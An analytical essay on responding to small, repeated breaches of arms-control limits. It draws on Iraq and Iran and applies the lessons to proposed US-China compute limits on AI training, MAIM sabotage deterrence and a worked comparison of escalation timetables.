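Iraq tested the limits on its weapons with small refusals. After the Gulf War the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, with sanctions to remain until inspectors were satisfied. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors photographing nuclear equipment. In September they held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days in a dispute over documents. The next summer Iraq kept a team waiting outside the agriculture ministry for about three weeks. In January 1993 it obstructed UN flights, and American, British and French aircraft bombed it.

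Each time, Iraq conceded enough to end the crisis, then started again some months later. This pattern wore down the coalition. By 1997 France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions. Iraq expelled the American inspectors that year, then readmitted them after Russia mediated. In November 1998 Iraq promised to cooperate while American bombers were in the air. A month later the chief inspector reported that it had not, and the United States and Britain bombed for four days. The inspectors had left before the bombing and did not return until 2002.

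Anyone keeping a running total of Iraq's obstructions would have concluded that it was hiding a great deal. In the early years it was, and it did not admit to its biological weapons programme until 1995. But after the invasion of 2003, American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and had not rebuilt its stocks. Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons, and he wanted to keep foreign inspectors away from his security services. An accurate count of obstructions was therefore a poor guide to how many weapons he had.

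### Ignore, match, warn or strike

Ignoring ambiguous evidence of a breach does no harm if there was no breach, but if there was one, the violator keeps the gain and has a precedent. A government can reduce that harm by recording the breach and telling the rival that it counts towards a total, without doing anything more. Iran's breach by two kilograms of low-enriched uranium hardly warranted a stronger response.

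Matching means taking away about as much as the violator gained, and it need not be violent. In June 1945 French troops refused to leave a part of Italy that France hoped to annex, and President Truman stopped supplying the French army until they left. Schelling admired this because it put pressure on France without giving it an attack to respond to. But a matching response works only if the violator still has something to lose. By 2019 American sanctions had taken most of what Iran had gained from the agreement. The Europeans' main penalty, the return of all UN sanctions, was far too large for a small breach, so they held it back for six years. If the evidence is wrong, an innocent rival will see the matching response as the first breach and may retaliate.

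An innocent rival can answer a warning with a deadline by explaining itself, though that can mean revealing military secrets. The warning also gives a guilty rival more time. Schelling held that a demand to undo something needs a deadline, because otherwise "tomorrow never comes". Giving a warning also commits a government to following through. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, point out that an adversary may ignore a declared line, but they do not advise giving up such lines.

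Noronha recommended a firm red line that was "not overly precise", so that Iran could not work right up to it. But Altman's findings suggest that vagueness encourages that kind of probing. Vagueness probably helps only a government that its rival already expects to act, and Noronha said that Washington should draw the line only if it had a record of using force. Schelling similarly suggested having a reputation for occasionally reacting when there was no need to. Building that reputation on doubtful evidence is dangerous, because some of the unnecessary reactions will fall on rivals who have done nothing.

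Striking hard at the first clear breach is the worst response if the evidence is wrong, since the government has then attacked a rival that kept its word. How sure the government should be before it strikes without warning depends on how much damage a violator could do during a warning period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unanswered breach would eventually do 100 units of harm, and that a strike does 30 and ends any breach. A warning does 2 and settles whether the breach is real, but lets a guilty rival do 10 more before the strike comes. Warning then does the least expected harm if the chance of a real breach is between about 3% and 70%. If a guilty rival could do 50 more instead, the range shrinks to between 10% and 35%, and above 35% an immediate strike does less expected harm.

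In 2019 Iran could have done little in a 60-day warning period, but by 2024 it could have done a great deal. Warnings were therefore most useful at the start, when the breaches seemed least to justify one. But the calculation also assumes that a strike ends the breach and that a warning settles the facts. The strikes of 2025 left the uranium unaccounted for, and years of warnings to Iraq neither ended its obstruction nor established what it had left. Both assumptions depend on inspectors still having access, so a government weighing a strike should count the loss of that access as part of the harm. If the total harm from the strike in the first example were 60 instead of 30, immediate attack would be the least harmful course only above a probability of about 83%.

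## Small, repeated breaches of AI limits: the proposed responses and a worked case

Iran had agreed to a written limit on its uranium, and inspectors could weigh the excess. The United States and China, whose companies develop most of the leading AI systems, have no binding agreement that limits how capable their systems may be or how much computing may be used to build them. So far they have agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep people involved in military decisions.

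Trump and Xi agreed on the warning system at the White House in September 2026. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

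Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report, describes a broader agreement, but the other accounts do not mention one. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Neither government has therefore accepted a numerical limit that it could exceed by a little. The two presidents are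 due to meet again in mid-December, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.

### What a limit might look like

Training an AI system takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Researchers measure the total in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call it the system's training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, defines a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to check all computing above it. Compute is only a rough guide to what a system can do, but the chips are expensive and leading developers need thousands of them, so a government can count them more easily than it can judge a rival's unfinished system.

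Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty based on such thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could wipe out humanity. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Some existing models exceeded the 10^24 limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept at a monitored site.

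A large data centre could exceed the limit quickly. At its rated speed, one H100 does 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Ten thousand would reach 10^24 in 28 hours. Real training runs below the rated speed, but the forbidden run could still finish within a week, whereas Iran's uranium stock grew over months.

Under the draft, an executive council must agree by consensus to any inspection of a suspected site, and the host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Each would still have its own intelligence services and would receive everything the treaty's technical staff collected.

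Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. A violator therefore could not claim that its excess was harmless, but the rule also leaves little room for honest mistakes, which Ostrom found common among first offenders in her villages. Enforcement still starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Depending on the violation, governments could go on to disrupt the project. The parties also commit to a process for settling disputes, to minimise unnecessary use of what the draft calls Protective Actions.

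*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases its proposed penalties on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that violates that treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, face diplomatic isolation and be brought before the UN Security Council. The proposed AI penalties include trade restrictions, the loss of licences to use chips, and chips that switch themselves off once they pass a cap. The automatic cut-off would come close to Schelling's ideal, because no president could postpone it. However, if the count was wrong, it would also shut down chips in a data centre that had stayed under the cap.

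### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, doubted that treaties would hold without a threat of force. They argued that armed forces want the capabilities a treaty would ban, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing to develop them in secret.

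They also expected rivals to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage. A state that seemed close to dominating the world through AI, or to losing control of its own system, would have to assume that others would disable its project first. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail. They thought the leading powers were already in this position, since large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

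To keep the arrangement stable, they want the powers to make their escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. Their example ladder runs from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but want governments to build data centres far from cities in case such attacks happen.

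The example ladder ranks responses by severity but specifies no timing. A government could spend months on each rung or start with an open cyberattack, so the proposal allows both slow and sharp escalation.

The lower rungs can also fail as signals, because a target that mistakes covert sabotage for an ordinary technical failure does not learn that it has crossed a line. The first American raids in Laos apparently failed in the same way. Unrecognized sabotage can still delay a project, but it cannot persuade a government to return to an agreed limit.

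### Gradual progress and doubtful threats

David Abecassis, one of the draft treaty's writers, had criticised the sabotage proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025). He set out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of them about red lines. It must be impossible to commit the forbidden act without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

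Hendrycks's example of a line was a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Abecassis thought a line there would leave far too little time to react. AI already helps researchers, and he expected it to speed up their work smoothly, so a state could advance by salami tactics without any step that obviously crossed the line. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model can improve a good deal after its main training. A foreign government would know even less. If it demanded inspections, it would have to back the demand with threats about a line it could not yet monitor.

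Abecassis also doubted that sabotage would stop a determined state. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. He acknowledged that this was a small sample. If sabotage only delays a project, he argued, the deterring state will probably have to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to escalate out of control.

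He wanted to draw the line much earlier, around advanced chip-making or the concentration of chips in data centres, where governments can see what is happening. A compute limit of 10^24 FLOP answers part of his objection because it is precise. A run ten times that size clearly breaks the limit, though a state can still exceed it by 1%.

In the same month, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compared the proposal with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and both sides know what will follow. They asked what level of American AI development China would treat as too much. They also doubted that either government would carry out its threats. The 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments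 also regard training an AI system as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues pointed out that a state loses its project whether it stops or carries on and suffers sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project is worth 100 and sabotage succeeds 80% of the time. The state loses 100 by stopping and an average of 80 by carrying on, so the threat fails. To make the threat work, the rival would have to add to the loss of the project a punishment worth more than 25, or offer something in return for stopping.

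This argument is much weaker for a small breach. Suppose the violator would lose only 5 by returning to the limit, and carrying on risks the whole project, worth 100. Even a 10% chance of sabotage would then be enough to deter the violator. But the violator has to believe that the other side would attack the project over an excess worth 5. In Ellsberg's terms, the critical risk is low, and the other side is also unlikely to carry out the threat.

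### The reply: ambiguity and early steps

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted their scheme. They repeated that fully automated AI research was a usable line, and said that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act.

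They also denied that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. This is weak evidence that the vague threat works, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A vague line may also work better against a sudden event, such as an attack that blacks out a country, than against a slow advance.

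Their argument about small steps is more relevant to pace. If a rival keeps going, they wrote, other states can use escalating interventions to show their rising discomfort and their willingness to go further. Early steps show the rival that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. They also force the rival to spend money on protection, and if it refuses to talk, its refusal gives other states better evidence of its intentions.

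McGeorge Bundy made much the same case for graduated pressure. In Vietnam, that approach suffered from unclear signals and from pressure that soon stopped increasing. A direct channel between Washington and Beijing might make the signals clearer if the two governments used it to explain their responses as well as to report accidents, but it would not keep the pressure increasing.

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's later review of the debate, put the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70%. If China did expect this, he thought there was a 60% chance that it would act strongly enough to delay American development by at least six months, and if it acted, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. He thought that gradual escalation could reveal where China's lines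 were and show that it was serious, which matters because Washington has heard many Chinese "final warnings" that came to nothing. His estimate concerns an open American race, so it is little help in predicting how either government would respond to a 10% excess over an agreed limit.

### A twelve-month ladder

A worked case shows how long a slow response can take. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and one of them starts to exceed it by 10%. The other government sees the first evidence at once and takes two months to confirm it. It then works through five responses, allowing two months for each to have an effect.

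The case also needs an assumption about how fast AI capability grows. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated that the length of tasks leading AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long skilled people take, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length doubles three times in a year.

| Month | Response | Capability, if it was 1 at the start |
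|---|---|---|
| 0 | first evidence | 1.0 |
| 2 | evidence confirmed; private request for an explanation | 1.4 |
| 4 | public accusation | 2.0 |
| 6 | loss of some benefits under the agreement | 2.8 |
| 8 | heavy economic sanctions | 4.0 |
| 10 | the strongest response the government will use | 5.7 |
| 12 | end of the last two-month wait | 8.0 |

By the time the last response has had two months to work, the violator's systems could handle tasks eight times as long as they could at the start. Most of that growth would happen before the strongest response began.

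The clock is rough for several reasons. A system that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Progress might slow down, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. The final figure would be 16 if capability doubled every three months, and about 3.3 if it doubled every seven. The other state's security also depends on the gap in capability between the two states, which would be smaller if both were creeping over the limit.

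The most serious problem is that the four-month figure comes from companies whose computing use was growing every year. A state that stays close to a fixed limit should progress more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a single 10% excess equals about one month of progress in methods. If the violator makes its training runs 10% larger every month, they will be 3.1 times the limit after a year. Better methods would make those runs equivalent to runs about 9.4 times the limit using the old methods. If the treaty's ban on research into better methods held, the runs would still be equivalent to only 3.1 times the limit.

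A slow ladder would therefore do little harm if the excess stayed at 10% and nobody improved their methods. It would do much more harm if the excess kept growing, so the responding government needs a running total. Each new run may then also need its own evidence, and the government would lose more time if it started a fresh two-month confirmation for each one.

The two months are an assumption. The draft treaty gives a host 24 hours to open a site, but a host that refuses, as Iran did, can delay confirmation for much longer.

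The violator could also exploit the ladder by returning to the limit just before the heavy sanctions in month 8, after eight months above it. If the responses then restarted from the bottom, it could do the same again, much as Iraq did with its inspectors. A government can prevent this by answering the next breach from the rung it had already reached, unless the violator has kept to the limit for some agreed period.

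### A sharp response and a short timetable

Suppose the government instead goes straight to its strongest response in month 2. Capability has grown by a factor of 1.4 by then, and reaches a factor of 2 after the response has had two months to work. This is eight months faster than the slow ladder, and it denies the violator most of the growth.

It also makes confirmation much more important. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of reviews take place during a real breach, and that a review detects a breach 80% of the time when there is one and reports one 5% of the time when there is none. After the first alarm, the chance that the breach is real is only about 46%. If a second, independent review agrees, the chance rises to about 93%. A government that struck at the first alarm would be wrong more often than right. Even if it struck only after confirmation, it would be wrong about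 one time in fourteen, and it could lose access to the sites it needed to inspect, as happened in Iran.

A third approach is to start with mild responses and set the timetable in advance. The agreement could call for a private request for an explanation on the day of the first alarm and a demand for an inspection a month later. Neither does much harm if the alarm is false, so the government need not wait for confirmation. If it confirms the breach in month 2, it withdraws some benefits at once, imposes heavy sanctions in month 3 and uses its strongest response in month 4.

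| | Slow ladder | Sharp first response | Short timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | month 2 | month 2 | month 0 |
| Strongest response begins | month 10 | month 2 | month 4 |
| Capability at that point | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Capability two months later | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Harm done if the evidence is wrong | small, if the suspect can clear itself early | large | small, if the suspect can clear itself early |

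The short timetable reaches the strongest response six months sooner than the slow ladder and two months later than the sharp one. Those two extra months give an innocent state time to explain itself and a guilty one several chances to stop. The short timetable keeps its advantage over the slow ladder under other assumptions about how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every seven months, it reaches about 1.8 times its starting level under the short timetable and 3.3 times under the slow ladder. If it doubles every three months, it reaches 4 times and 16 times. If capability grew very fast, even two extra months could matter, and a sharp response might be worth its risks.

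The timetable is harder to keep than to write. Johnson would not approve raids even a few weeks ahead, and a president facing a nuclear-armed rival would probably be at least as reluctant. A violator can also ignore a deadline, as Saddam Hussein did, or use its knowledge of how long each step lasts to plan around it. And if the agreement requires consensus, the accused state can block the inspection in month 1, so the other government would need to treat a refusal as grounds for the next step and rely on penalties it can impose alone.

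The strongest response need not be military. A government should probably announce only what it is willing to do, even if that is just leaving the agreement. If it threatens an attack in month 4 and then does nothing, the violator will learn that it can ignore the dates.

### Which lessons from Vietnam apply

McCone and later critics argued that slow pressure suggests weak resolve. That concern is strong for AI limits, because no government has ever enforced a limit on AI training and a violator would have no record to judge by. It could cite Trump's reluctance to add guardrails, and the general view that attacking a data centre is unthinkable, as reasons to doubt enforcement. It would learn more from a heavy first response than from a mild one. But Hanoi seems to have taken even the first small raids seriously, and a government that took modest steps on the dates it had announced would show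 that it follows through on schedule, which Johnson never showed.

The argument about adaptation holds only in part. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a very large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which would add several years. A twelve-month ladder would therefore not let a violator build the equivalent of Hanoi's missile defences. But the violator gains a trained system, which is harder to undo than most of what Hanoi gained by waiting, because the system is a set of files that may survive the destruction of the data centre. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their draft, adds that monitors would then have to watch even small clusters capable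 of running it.

China is also adapting to pressure that Washington has already applied. Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought China was probably many years behind. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again in the week of the Shenzhen summit. These controls may have other merits, but they leave Washington with less to threaten if China later breaks an AI limit, just as American sanctions on Iran had left it with less to threaten before Iran's first breach in 2019.

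Evidence of a small excess would often be ambiguous, which favours mild first steps. The draft treaty counts operations either as they are or converted to a standard 16-bit format, whichever gives the higher total. A developer that trained in an 8-bit format and counted two operations as one could honestly report half the official figure, a much larger discrepancy than a 10% excess. The violator might also be a private company that its government had failed to supervise. A government that responded with sabotage would be treating an accounting error or a company's misconduct as a bid for dominance.

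The risk of a wider war is at least as serious as it was in 1965, because in the worked case the state facing the response has nuclear weapons itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. These dangers weigh heavily against a sharp military response to a small breach and less against sharp economic measures, though those can also lead to escalating retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

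The scholars who thought that pace mattered little in Vietnam argued that Hanoi had a greater stake in the South than the United States did. Two rivals in AI may have roughly equal stakes, because each fears that the other could dominate it. Neither could then count on the other to give up first, so the pace of a response might matter more than it did in Vietnam.

The stakes in a single small breach are much lower. A demand to return to 10^24 FLOP is clear and modest, closer to what Kennedy asked for in Laos than to what Johnson asked of Hanoi. But if the excess grew until the violator believed it was close to a decisive lead, stopping would mean giving up the project, and the violator might resist as stubbornly as Hanoi did. An early response therefore has an advantage whatever the doubling time, because the violator can still comply without giving up much.
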